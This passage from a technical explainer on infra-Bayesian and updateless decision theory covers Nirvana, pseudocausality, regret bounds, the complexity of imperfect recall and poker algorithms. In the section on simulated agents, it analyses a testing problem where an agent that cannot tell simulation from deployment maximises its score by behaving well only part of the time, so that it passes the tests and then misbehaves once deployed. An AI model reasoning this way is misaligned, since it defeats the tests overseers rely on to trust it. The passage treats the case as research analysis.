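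The continuity condition limits how much the distant future of a policy can affect the present. For any margin, however small, there must be a time such that if two policies agree until then, every environment in the set now treats them the same to within that margin. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the condition allows an Omega that fills the box only if it expects the agent to one-box for the next 100 rounds. A change to the policy at round 1,000,000 then makes no difference until about round 999,900. The condition rules out an Omega that requires the agent to one-box forever, because a change at any later round could then empty the box today.

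Without a condition like continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, a predictor might give an agent a reward of 1 − 1/n today if the agent would first press a button on day n, and nothing if it would never press it. Whatever day the agent picks, the next day would have been better. The continuity condition rules this predictor out because two policies can agree for a million days and still receive very different rewards today, almost 1 for one and 0 for the other.

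The theorem also assumes that the agent remembers its history, so it doesn't cover the absent-minded driver, and that the agent already has the right hypothesis about the predictor. Kosoy and Appel admit that testing their theory on famous puzzles in this way is a kind of cheating, and they are much more interested in whether an agent could learn what sort of problem it faces.

### When the agent can't expose a false prediction

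Kosoy and Appel divide problems into three classes:

- In a causal problem, the environment responds only to the agent's actions, though the agent may not know which environment it is in. The urn with black and yellow balls is an example.
- In a pseudocausal problem, the environment may also respond to a prediction, but a false prediction always leaves the agent some chance of proving it false.
- Acausal problems allow any dependence on the policy. They include problems in which a false prediction can keep the agent out of the only situation where it would have acted differently from the prediction.

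Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal. If Omega wrongly expects a refusal, there is still a 50% chance that the coin lands tails and the agent can pay. Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal too, because the agent always gets to choose its boxes.

Nirvana can fail in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Omega puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the other box on seeing the million. Suppose Omega never errs. The agent needs an instruction for a full box and another for an empty one, which gives four policies:

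| Policy | Omega expects one-boxing if full | Omega expects two-boxing if full, one-boxing if empty | Omega always expects two-boxing | Worst case | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 1,000,000 | 0 | unlimited | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 1,000,000 | unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | unlimited | 0 | unlimited | 0 | 0 |
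| Always two-box | unlimited | unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The infra-Bayesian agent sees no difference between the second policy and the last, although in reality the second earns a thousand times as much. If Omega wrongly expects an agent with the second policy to two-box every time, the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The agent never sees a full box, so it never shows that it would have left the $1,000 behind. Nirvana forces the prediction to match the policy only on branches the agent has some chance of reaching.

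Perfect prediction causes no trouble if the agent's policy prevents a bad situation. In counterfactual blackmail, a program that the researcher wrongly expects to pay receives the virus and can then refuse. Perfect prediction does cause trouble when an agent can reach a good situation only if its policy is to accept a loss there. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a traveller whom the driver wrongly expects to cheat dies in the desert without a chance to pay.

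Changing Omega's rule in the transparent game shows the difference. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is then to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. An agent with this policy finds a full box and gets $1,001,000. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to two-box at an empty box, the box is empty, and the agent proves the prediction false by taking only one box. Nirvana therefore works here, even though Omega is still a perfect predictor.

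A small error rate also fixes the original transparent game. Suppose Omega fills the box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it full. A misjudged one-boxer then has an ε chance of seeing the million and reaching Nirvana. Since Nirvana's reward is unlimited, any positive ε makes Murphy predict correctly. One-boxing on a full box then scores 1,000,000, while always two-boxing scores 1,000 + 1,000,000ε, so one-boxing is better for any ε below 0.999.

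The argument fails if Nirvana is worth only a finite amount. Kosoy and Appel still came to prefer a version in which Nirvana gives the highest ordinary reward, 1, at every step from then on, because the mathematics is cleaner and fits better with learning theory. Appel illustrates the problem with a driver in Parfit's hitchhiker who is right 99% of the time. Death is worth 0, survival after paying 0.4, and survival without paying 0.5. If the driver predicts cheating but the traveller would pay, the traveller has a 1% chance of reaching the city and then Nirvana. If Nirvana is worth 100, this false prediction is worth 1 to the traveller, so Murphy chooses the correct prediction, which is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. If Nirvana is worth 1, the false prediction is worth only 0.01, so Murphy chooses that instead. Cheating is worth 0.005 in the worst case either way. The traveller still pays, but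 the margin shrinks from 0.391 to 0.005, and Appel warns that small changes to the problem could lead the agent to choose wrongly.

Kosoy and Appel have other ways to represent a perfect Omega in the transparent game. One is to give an event an infinitely small probability instead of ruling it out, which restores the threat of Nirvana. Another is to list the outcomes of each policy directly and leave Nirvana out, in which case the Maximin UDT theorem still applies. But the direct list doesn't translate faithfully into a set of ordinary environments, and Appel thinks practical algorithms are much more likely to come from that restricted form.

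### Doing without Nirvana

One critic of the theory objected that Nirvana only produces the result its designers built into it. They assign infinite value to the cases they want the worst-case rule to ignore, when they could simply have excluded those cases. On this view, the failure in the transparent game reflects the general problem that the construction gives no reason for an agent to care about a predictor's expectations.

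Kosoy replied that the theory doesn't need Nirvana if it uses semi-environments. In an ordinary environment, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to 1, but in a semi-environment they may add up to less. When the agent acts against the prediction, every next observation gets probability zero and the history stops.

This removes the infinite reward but doesn't fully answer the critic, because the modeller still has to write into the hypothesis what the predictor responds to and arrange for contradictory histories to vanish. Appel later found a less arbitrary origin for the rule. Suppose a hypothesis describes the whole world from outside, including the agent. The most obvious way to translate it into the agent's point of view, to find what the agent should expect from each of its policies, produces Nirvana automatically.

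For Kosoy, the more important point is that causal and evidential decision theory both assume an agent that already knows how its world works, whereas real agents have to find out. Kosoy therefore judges a theory by what happens when a learning agent meets the same kind of predictor repeatedly. Ordinary reinforcement learners can fail to reach the best reward in such games, but Kosoy says an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal.

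### Fuzzy infra-Bayesianism and repeated games

The fifth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the sequence that Brittany Gelb began publishing in 2025, develops this approach without Nirvana. (Appel, writing as Diffractor, now sends newcomers to Gelb's sequence because the original posts use obsolete notation.)

Gelb's basic object is a contribution, a list of non-negative weights on outcomes that add up to at most 1. If they add up to less than 1, the difference is the probability of a logical contradiction. A hypothesis uses a closed, convex set of contributions, and if a contribution is in the set, so is every smaller one, down to zero. Gelb calls such sets fuzzy because a probability distribution can belong to one partially. If we have to scale a distribution down to 70% of its weight before it fits in the set, its degree of membership is 0.7.

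The agent minimises loss, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and Murphy picks the contribution with the greatest expected loss. Missing weight adds no loss, so a contradiction is as good for the agent as the best possible outcome. Murphy therefore has the same reason to avoid a contradiction as to avoid Nirvana.

A repeated game with a perfect predictor then works as follows:

1. At the start of a round, Murphy picks any policy as the prediction.
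2. As long as the agent's actions agree with the prediction, the next observation has the probabilities that the game would give it for an agent with the predicted policy.
3. If an action disagrees with the prediction, the weight on that history vanishes.
4. When the round ends, Murphy picks a new prediction.

In counterfactual mugging, receiving $10,000 has a loss of 0, losing $100 has a loss of 1, and staying level has a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. If the agent pays and Omega expects payment, the average loss is 0.5. If the agent pays but Omega expects a refusal, the loss is 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495, all from the heads branch. The worst case for paying is therefore 0.5. If the agent refuses, the loss is 0.990 when Omega expects the refusal and 0 when Omega expects payment, so the worst case is 0.990. The agent pays because paying has the lower worst-case loss.

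The same method gives the right answer in evidential blackmail, where the program has a 0.4% chance of a $150 million scandal and the researcher's message asks for $100 million. If we count a loss of $150 million as 1, the worst-case loss is 0.668 for paying and 0.004 for refusing, which is the unavoidable risk of the scandal.

In the transparent game with an imperfect Omega, the number of rounds now matters. Suppose ε is 1%, and give $1,001,000 a loss of 0, $1,000,000 a loss of 0.001 and $1,000 a loss of 0.999. If Murphy has Omega wrongly expect two-boxing, a one-boxer finds an empty box 99% of the time and can't prove the mistake. The other 1% of the weight vanishes. Over many rounds, these small reductions multiply. The worst-case average losses per round are:

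| Rounds | One-box if full, two-box if empty | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |

After one round, the two policies are tied because a 1% chance of a contradiction is too small to deter Murphy. Over 1,000 rounds, Murphy does the most harm by predicting wrongly in only about 100, since more mistakes would remove too much of the remaining weight. As the number of rounds grows, the one-boxer's worst-case loss approaches its true loss of 0.001.

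Gelb proves that this happens in every pseudocausal game, using a definition of pseudocausality that refers to the best policy. A game is pseudocausal if it has a best policy π* such that, whenever π* could have produced every history that another policy leads to, that policy is also a best policy. The transparent game with a perfect Omega is not pseudocausal. An agent that always two-boxes always sees an empty box and takes both. The best policy of two-boxing only at an empty box could have produced the same history, yet always two-boxing is far from the best policy. The other best policy, always one-boxing, fails the condition in the same way.

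The theorem concerns an agent that plays the game forever and discounts later rounds less and less. In the limit, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee in Gelb's model equals the loss of the best policy in the real game. Any sequence of policies that becomes optimal in the model also becomes optimal in the game. The proof generalises the calculation in the table. If the agent follows π*, every prediction that makes it do worse than the best policy also destroys at least a fixed share of the weight. Murphy can therefore gain from only a limited number of such predictions, and their effect on the average shrinks as the game goes on.

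Kosoy leans toward thinking that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in games that aren't pseudocausal. In the transparent game, an agent that has learned to expect an empty box may believe that it will never see a full one. If it does see one, a learner should drop the hypothesis that ruled this out and rely on its other hypotheses. An updateless agent would instead keep following the best policy under the refuted hypothesis, which Kosoy calls "too updateless". The critic answered that a good learner should solve these games despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspects that this is provably impossible but hasn't given a proof.

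Pseudocausality may not be the right boundary for every theory of this kind. Kosoy has also developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the physical world instead of the agent's observations. Kosoy says a physicalist agent would one-box in a repeated transparent game but might depart from updateless decision theory in other problems. Suppose an agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes, but a physicalist agent might two-box, because if it never intended to press one of the buttons, it doesn't regard an agent that pressed that button as really itself.

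### What low regret promises

These results assume that the agent's model already includes the predictor. To learn about the predictor, an agent starts with a class of hypotheses and has to do well whichever of them is true. The usual measure is regret. Let V(π, H) be the worst-case score of a policy π under a partial hypothesis H. Then

regret of π on H = max over π′ of V(π′, H) − V(π, H)

The regret of a policy π on a hypothesis H is the difference between the best guarantee available to someone who knows that H is true and the guarantee that π provides. Kosoy and Appel call a class of hypotheses learnable if some way of choosing policies makes regret shrink to zero on every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives more weight to the future.

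Low regret thus guarantees only a minimum payoff. Suppose an agent guesses the bits of a sequence and earns $1 for each correct guess. Its hypothesis class includes the hypothesis that every other bit is 0. Someone who knew this could guarantee an average of only 50 cents per guess, since Murphy can make all the other guesses wrong. If the hypothesis is true, an agent with low regret will earn an average of at least about 50 cents per guess in the long run. Low regret doesn't guarantee more than this, even if the remaining bits follow an obvious pattern, unless the class also includes a hypothesis that describes the pattern.

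An agent could instead compare each policy, in every possible environment, with the best policy for that environment, and choose the one whose greatest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung have studied a weighted version of this rule. Kosoy objects that the rule doesn't work well with learning. The closest equivalent in learning theory measures an agent's regret when an opponent can change the rewards at will, and in Markov decision processes no agent can keep this regret low with a reasonable amount of data.

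Some hypothesis classes aren't learnable because they contain traps, which are mistakes that an agent can't undo. Suppose an agent must choose once between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 every day and the other to nothing forever, and the class contains two hypotheses that disagree about which door is which. Whichever door the agent picks, it has the maximum regret under one of the hypotheses. Choosing at random still leaves an expected regret of one half under each, however patient the agent is. A class with only one of the hypotheses would be learnable, because the agent would know which door to avoid. In Gelb's repeated games, each round starts afresh, so a mistake in one round can't ruin the next.

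Kosoy and Appel prove that if a class of hypotheses is learnable, an agent can learn it by giving every hypothesis in the class some positive prior probability and following the policy with the best average worst-case score. The proof doesn't establish how quickly the agent learns or how much computation it needs.

### Bounds on the speed of learning

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies how fast an agent can learn in a simple setting. A multi-armed bandit is a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees the outcome. Here each arm has a fixed set of possible distributions over outcomes, and in each round an adversary may pick any distribution from that set. The agent doesn't know the set, only a class of hypotheses about it.

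Suppose arm A pays $1 with a probability that can vary between 0.3 and 0.6, and arm B with a probability that can vary between 0.4 and 0.5. The benchmark is then 40 cents a round, which arm B guarantees on average. An agent that earns this much has no regret, even if arm A paid out 60% of the time.

For certain classes of hypotheses that resemble the linear models of ordinary bandit theory, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves that its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret falls by about half each time the number of rounds quadruples. The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the adversary will do under that hypothesis. Kosoy also proves lower bounds on regret for some special cases.

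*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this approach to a much wider range of problems. Each model assigns every decision a convex set of distributions over outcomes, and the adversary can choose from the set based on everything that has happened so far. Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of models an agent can learn with regret that grows as time raised to a power less than 1. They apply the theory to linear bandits and to reinforcement learning with finitely many states, and improve on earlier bounds in both. They don't address how much computation their methods need.

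Neither paper gives a bound designed for predicted policies. Both use sets of ordinary probability distributions, without the missing weight that handles contradictions in Gelb's model. In the reinforcement learning case, what happens next depends on the current state and action, so Omega's prediction would have to be part of the state, but the agent can't see it.

A bandit problem can include a predictor if each arm is a policy for a whole round. In counterfactual mugging, the arm "pay on tails" would yield $10,000 half the time and −$100 the other half, while "refuse" would always yield 0. An agent that tries both arms soon learns that the first is better, without knowing why. But this only works for small problems. An agent with two actions and 20 possible observations has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) policies, and would have to learn about each one separately unless its hypotheses connect them. Kosoy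 dismisses this approach as blind trial and error, because the aim is an agent that exploits regularities in how its world and its predictors behave. In the reply to the critic, Kosoy wrote that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the more general models that counterfactual mugging requires, but that one very probably exists.

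## The computational cost of scoring whole policies

The number of policies grows even faster when an agent acts more than once. Suppose an agent makes five decisions with two actions each, and receives one of two observations between decisions. Suppose also that its earlier actions don't affect its observations or the value of its later actions, so that only the observations so far matter. The agent then has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions at each of them, so there are 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion.

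If the ex ante score is separable, the agent can use backward induction to find the best policy without scoring every policy. It starts with the 16 decision points at the last step, evaluates both actions at each, and records the better action and its value. It then does the same for the 8 points one step earlier, where an action's value includes the recorded values of the decision points that may follow. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the start. The 31 decision points take two evaluations each, or 62 in total.

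| Decisions | Decision points | Deterministic policies | Evaluations in backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 14 |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 62 |
| 6 | 63 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 126 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 2,046 |

A computer that scored a billion policies per second would take about two seconds to score every policy for five decisions and 292 years for six. Backward induction also becomes slow eventually, because the tree doubles in size with each decision, but its running time stays proportional to the size of the tree.

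If earlier actions do matter, the agent has to distinguish histories by its actions as well as its observations. Five decisions then give 341 decision points, and backward induction takes 682 evaluations. Most of the 341 instructions in a complete policy are for points that the policy's earlier actions rule out. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, leave such instructions blank, which brings the number of policies back down to 2³¹. This is safe only if nobody responds to the blank instructions. Omega does respond to them in Kosoy's example, where it fills a box only if the agent would one-box whichever of two buttons it pressed.

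### What a predictor does to backward induction

With backward induction, an agent can choose the action at one decision point without considering the rest of the policy. In a policy-dependent environment, the best action at one point may depend on what the policy prescribes at every other point. In the extreme case, a predictor pays $1 for just one of the 2.1 billion policies and nothing for the rest. An agent that can only try policies one at a time rules out only one with each failure, and on average has to try about half of them.

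The problem can be just as hard when the agent knows the predictor's rule and the rule is simple. Suppose the predictor has a list of conditions, each about three instructions, such as "the agent pays on observation 4, or refuses on observation 9, or pays on observation 12". It picks a condition at random and pays $1 if the agent's policy meets it. To find out whether any policy is certain to earn the dollar, the agent has to solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It is NP-complete if its own solutions are also easy to check. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

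Many policy-dependent problems are much easier than this. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's reward depends on only one instruction, so the agent can credit the reward to that instruction as if the reward arrived when the agent paid. Paying on tails then contributes 4,950 to the ex ante score regardless of the rest of the policy. If every reward in a larger problem depends on a single instruction, 62 evaluations are still enough for 31 decision points. The difficulty comes from rewards that depend on combinations of instructions, as in the game where the agent earns $10 only if it would print different letters on seeing 1 and 2.

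Even then, the agent can save work if only a few instructions interact. If the predictor responds to three of the 31 instructions, the agent can try all eight settings of those three and use backward induction for the other 28, which takes 8 × 56 = 448 evaluations. If the predictor responds to 20, the same method takes about 23 million evaluations.

Problems that split into separate rounds are also manageable. If a predictor looks only at the agent's instructions for the current round, and the payoffs from different rounds add up, the agent can solve each round separately. Ten rounds with four possible policies each then take 40 evaluations instead of the 1,048,576 needed to try every combination. An agent can also search a short list of policies, as in Demski's early-stage policy selection, but it may miss a better policy that isn't on the list.

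### Simulated agents and forgetful agents

Game theorists encountered a closely related problem in games where players forget. An "information set" is a group of decision points that a player can't tell apart, so the player must follow the same instruction at each of them. If Omega predicts an agent by simulating it, and the simulated agent sees exactly what the real one sees, their two choices belong to the same information set. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated choice comes first and the real agent doesn't remember it. The agent is therefore like the absent-minded driver, who can't tell whether he is at the first exit or the second.

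*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the practical example of simulating an AI agent to check that it will be trustworthy in the real world. The real-world agent generally can't use what its simulated version learned, so the paper models the two as one agent with imperfect recall.

Forgetting makes the search for a good policy much harder. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree when the players have perfect recall. They also proved that determining whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard.

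Tewolde and colleagues show that this result holds even without an opponent. They ask whether a single player has a policy, possibly randomised, whose ex ante score reaches a given target. The depth of a tree is the largest number of moves on any path through it, including chance moves.

| Player's memory | Restrictions on the game | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | None | Polynomial in the size of the tree |
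| Absent-minded | Depth 3, one information set | NP-hard |
| Imperfect recall, but not absent-minded | Depth 4, two actions per information set | NP-hard |
| Imperfect recall, but not absent-minded | Depth 3, three actions per information set | NP-hard |

The trees in the last three rows are shallow but can be very wide. Approximating the best score is also hard. For games like those in the second row, no algorithm can get within a chosen margin of the best score in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the precision required, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly and without error.

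These results don't make every problem that includes a simulation hard. If Omega uses a simulation in counterfactual mugging, the simulated choice and the real one are in the same information set but on different branches, and each is the agent's first decision. The agent has nothing to forget, so the problem has perfect recall. The game with the numbers 1 and 2 does involve forgetting if the predictor uses a simulation, because the real agent doesn't remember the letter that its simulated version printed.

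An agent's ex ante score is a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, and every choice it makes on a path, simulated or real, can raise the degree of the polynomial. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe a testing problem of this kind. A tester simulates an agent up to twice, going ahead with each simulation with probability 4/5, and then deploys the agent if it has behaved well every time. In deployment, the agent earns 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves badly in a simulation, it earns 0. It can't tell a simulation from deployment, so it behaves well with the same probability g in both. Its ex ante score is

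(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) · (10 − 9g)

The first bracket is the probability of reaching deployment and the second is the average reward there. Always behaving well scores 1 and always behaving badly scores 2. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which scores 2.43. But an agent that starts by always behaving badly can't find this policy through small improvements. If it behaves well 1% of the time, its score falls slightly below 2, because it gives up some reward in deployment and hardly improves its chance of getting there.

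Always behaving badly is ratifiable in Cooper and colleagues' sense, since no small shift in the policy raises its score. Ratifiable policies are easier to compute than optimal ones. Repeatedly adjusting the policy in the direction that raises the score fastest will find an approximately ratifiable policy in time polynomial in the precision required, but that policy may be poor.

Some kinds of forgetting are also less costly than others. An agent can still find its best policy in polynomial time if everything it forgets can be traced to forgetting its own past actions. Carminati and colleagues measure how much a player can forget by a number k. Their method represents the player's policies in a structure whose size is at most proportional to

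N · (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹

where N is the number of nodes in the game tree and b is the largest number of actions available at any point. With two actions, each increase of 1 in k triples this bound, so the method is practical only when k is small. It also excludes absent-mindedness, and so can't handle a Newcomb's problem in which the simulated and real choices come one after the other in the same information set.

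### Worst cases that can't be worked out separately

Worst-case scoring can make a problem computationally hard even when there is no predictor and the agent forgets nothing. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and wants the policy with the best worst-case score. If the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case in one state doesn't limit the worst case in another, backward induction still works. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that the standard algorithms for ordinary Markov decision processes then carry over.

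Evaluating situations separately instead of scoring whole policies can lead an agent to choose the worse option. For example, an agent can take $3 or enter a building, where it will end up in one of two rooms with equal chance. A hidden switch puts $10 in the first room if it is up and in the second room if it is down. Entering is worth $5 on average whichever way the switch is set. But backward induction gives each room its worst-case value of $0, because either room may be empty. It therefore values entering at $0, and the agent takes the $3.

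With one switch, the agent can check both settings. With 50 switches there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and rules about which settings can occur together may leave no easy way to find the worst one. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that finding the best policy in a robust Markov decision process is strongly NP-hard when the set of transition probabilities can have any form. ("Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small.) Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case score of a single fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

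An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of this kind, so computing its worst-case scores is at least as hard. The constants in a-measures don't remove this difficulty, because the agent has to find its plan before it can calculate them.

### Game-playing programs that score unreached histories

Despite these results, programs that play poker routinely score behaviour at decision points they don't reach. Many of them build on counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. The algorithm plays a game against itself many times and keeps a running total for each action at each information set. In every round it does the following for each player:

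1. It works out how likely chance and the opponent are to bring the player to each decision point, assuming that the player's own earlier actions all lead there.
2. It uses these probabilities to weight what each available action would earn if the player then continued with its current policy.
3. It subtracts what the current policy would earn from that point, and adds the difference to the action's running total, called its regret.
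4. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. Actions with regrets of 3, 1 and −2 get probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0.

Step 1 leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the decision point so that the algorithm can improve decisions the player never currently reaches. For example, a poker player who always folds a certain hand never faces the bets that would follow a call. If the algorithm weighted those later decisions by how often the player reached them, it would never improve them, and calling might look bad only because the player would play badly afterwards. Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps improving those decisions, so the player starts to call if calling turns out to be worthwhile.

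In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both have perfect recall, the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing policy alone. Each equilibrium policy also has the best possible score against an opponent who knows it and responds in the most damaging way. The algorithm finds these policies without listing every possible policy, because it handles each information set separately.

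The information sets still affect one another, as Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm illustrated in 2017 with a game called Coin Toss. In a game of this kind, Ann sees the result of a fair coin toss, which Ben can't see. She can either sell the coin to a third party or play. If she sells, she gains $50 if the coin landed heads and loses $50 if it landed tails. If she plays, Ben guesses the result, and she pays him $100 if he is right and receives $100 if he is wrong. Assume that Ben loses whatever Ann gains, including from a sale, and that she knows how often he will guess heads:

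| How often Ben guesses heads | Ann's best result after heads | Ann's best result after tails | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 (play) | −50 (sell) | 25 |
| 1/4 of the time | 50 (either) | −50 (either) | 0 |
| 1/2 of the time | 50 (sell) | 0 (play) | 25 |
| Always | 50 (sell) | 100 (play) | 75 |

Ben does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. If we swap the sale prices, so that Ann gains $50 by selling after tails and loses $50 by selling after heads, he should guess heads three quarters of the time. Ben guesses only when Ann hasn't sold the coin, and the payoffs for guessing are the same in both versions, yet his best policy depends on what she would have earned by selling. If he looked only at the guessing stage, he might reasonably settle on guessing heads half the time, which would cost him $25 a game on average.

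A poker program that recalculates its policy for part of a game while playing can't treat that part as a complete game, because it must also account for what its opponent could have earned elsewhere in the game with each possible hand. An infra-Bayesian agent needs the constants that record the value of excluded branches for much the same reason.

Newer algorithms extend this approach to players who forget. Step 1 assumes the player acted to reach the current decision point, but this is ambiguous for an absent-minded player, who might reach the same information set once or several times. In their 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues therefore treat each information set as a separate player and update its action probabilities according to how a small change would affect the ex ante score. Their methods use regrets as in steps 3 and 4. One successful version, regret matching plus, resets negative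 totals to zero after every round.

The paper compares these methods with several others on 61 problems, including versions of the testing problem with more simulations and scenarios. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, finished on only 28% of the problems. On a testing problem with 540,000 nodes, Gurobi's best policy after four hours scored 6.41, while regret matching reached 8.54 in about 20 seconds. On the subset of problems reported in the main text, the faster methods found the best score whenever Gurobi could confirm it. However, the faster methods don't guarantee a good policy, and the paper constructs a problem in which all of them settle on one that is arbitrarily worse than the best.

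### An infra-Bayesian program

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Manish Aryal and colleagues present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may contain infinitely many a-measures, but their program stores only the extreme points, which are the corners of the set. In the urn with 90 balls, for example, the worst case for any bet comes when the share of black balls is either 0 or 2/3, so the program can ignore every value in between. The infra-Bayesian update is linear before rescaling, so an observation can't create new corners, and the program only has to update the ones it already has.

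The program also limits the number of policies by choosing from a finite list of probabilities for each action. With steps of 0.1, it would have 11 policies for one decision between two actions. This method becomes impractical for long sequences of decisions, since 31 decision points would give about 2 × 10³² combinations.

Aryal and colleagues test the program on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The ex ante score is therefore

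10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

This score rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it, so the program correctly one-boxes above the threshold and two-boxes below it. At 90% accuracy, for example, one-boxing scores 9 and two-boxing scores 2.

The program is given all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it doesn't have to learn anything or consider a worst case. Any method that scored whole policies in the same model would make the same choices. An evidential agent also one-boxes when the predictor is accurate enough, so the test doesn't show whether the program handles unreached branches differently from an agent that updates. Counterfactual mugging would show this, but the paper doesn't include it, and the program handles only one-step problems.

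A second experiment does involve learning. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but it doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe, with only these payoffs, or risky, in which case the arm that pays more often also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more often but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

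| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

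The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 choices in which the trap has a 1% chance of going off each time. Choosing the trapped arm once would then give a regret of 9.6, and choosing the worse arm 99 times in a safe world would give 39.6. On those numbers, even a Bayesian that always chose the trapped arm in the risky 1% of worlds would add only 9.6 to its average regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution adds more regret than this, so it is worthwhile only if the designer has good reason to distrust the prior.

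Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their program handles only small sets of hypotheses and that its regret still grows in proportion to time. They leave multi-step problems to future work. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 regret bounds already cover some of these problems by treating the policy for a whole episode as a single action. But their algorithm for robust Markov decision processes isn't computationally efficient. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match that. Such an algorithm is known for agents that can see what their opponent did in each round, but Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural in their setting, where the "opponent" stands for everything the agent's model leaves undetermined.

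## What training rewards on branches that never occur

The program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* chose among policies inside a model that already contained the predictor. Most reinforcement learners start without such a model. They act, collect rewards and shift their policy towards actions that seemed to earn more. Whether they reach the policy with the best ex ante score depends on how the training method connects rewards to actions. Counterfactual mugging is hard for these learners because the large reward arrives on the heads branch, where the agent does nothing.

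### What a policy gradient leaves out

Suppose an agent plays counterfactual mugging many times and pays $100 after tails with probability p. After heads, Omega samples one simulated choice from the agent's policy and gives the agent $10,000 if that choice is to pay. The expected payoff before the coin flip is $4,950p, so the best policy is always to pay.

A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, then makes each action it took more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. On average, these adjustments are meant to follow the slope of the expected reward with respect to p. Bell and colleagues left such methods to later work. The derivation below doesn't come from a published source, but it needs only the formula for the probability of a history.

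As before, the probability of a history h is a product of two parts, α(h) from the policy's choices of action and e(h) from the observations. The ex ante score is the sum of α(h) · e(h) · u(h) over all histories. By the product rule of calculus, its slope is

Σ α′(h) · e(h) · u(h) + Σ α(h) · e′(h) · u(h)

where a prime marks the rate of change with p. In an ordinary environment the observations don't depend on the policy, so e′ is zero and the second sum vanishes. A standard policy gradient therefore estimates only the first sum. In counterfactual mugging, the two sums are as follows:

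| History | Reward | α(h) | e(h) | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Omega predicts payment | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5p | 0 | 5,000 |
| Heads, Omega predicts refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5(1 − p) | 0 | 0 |
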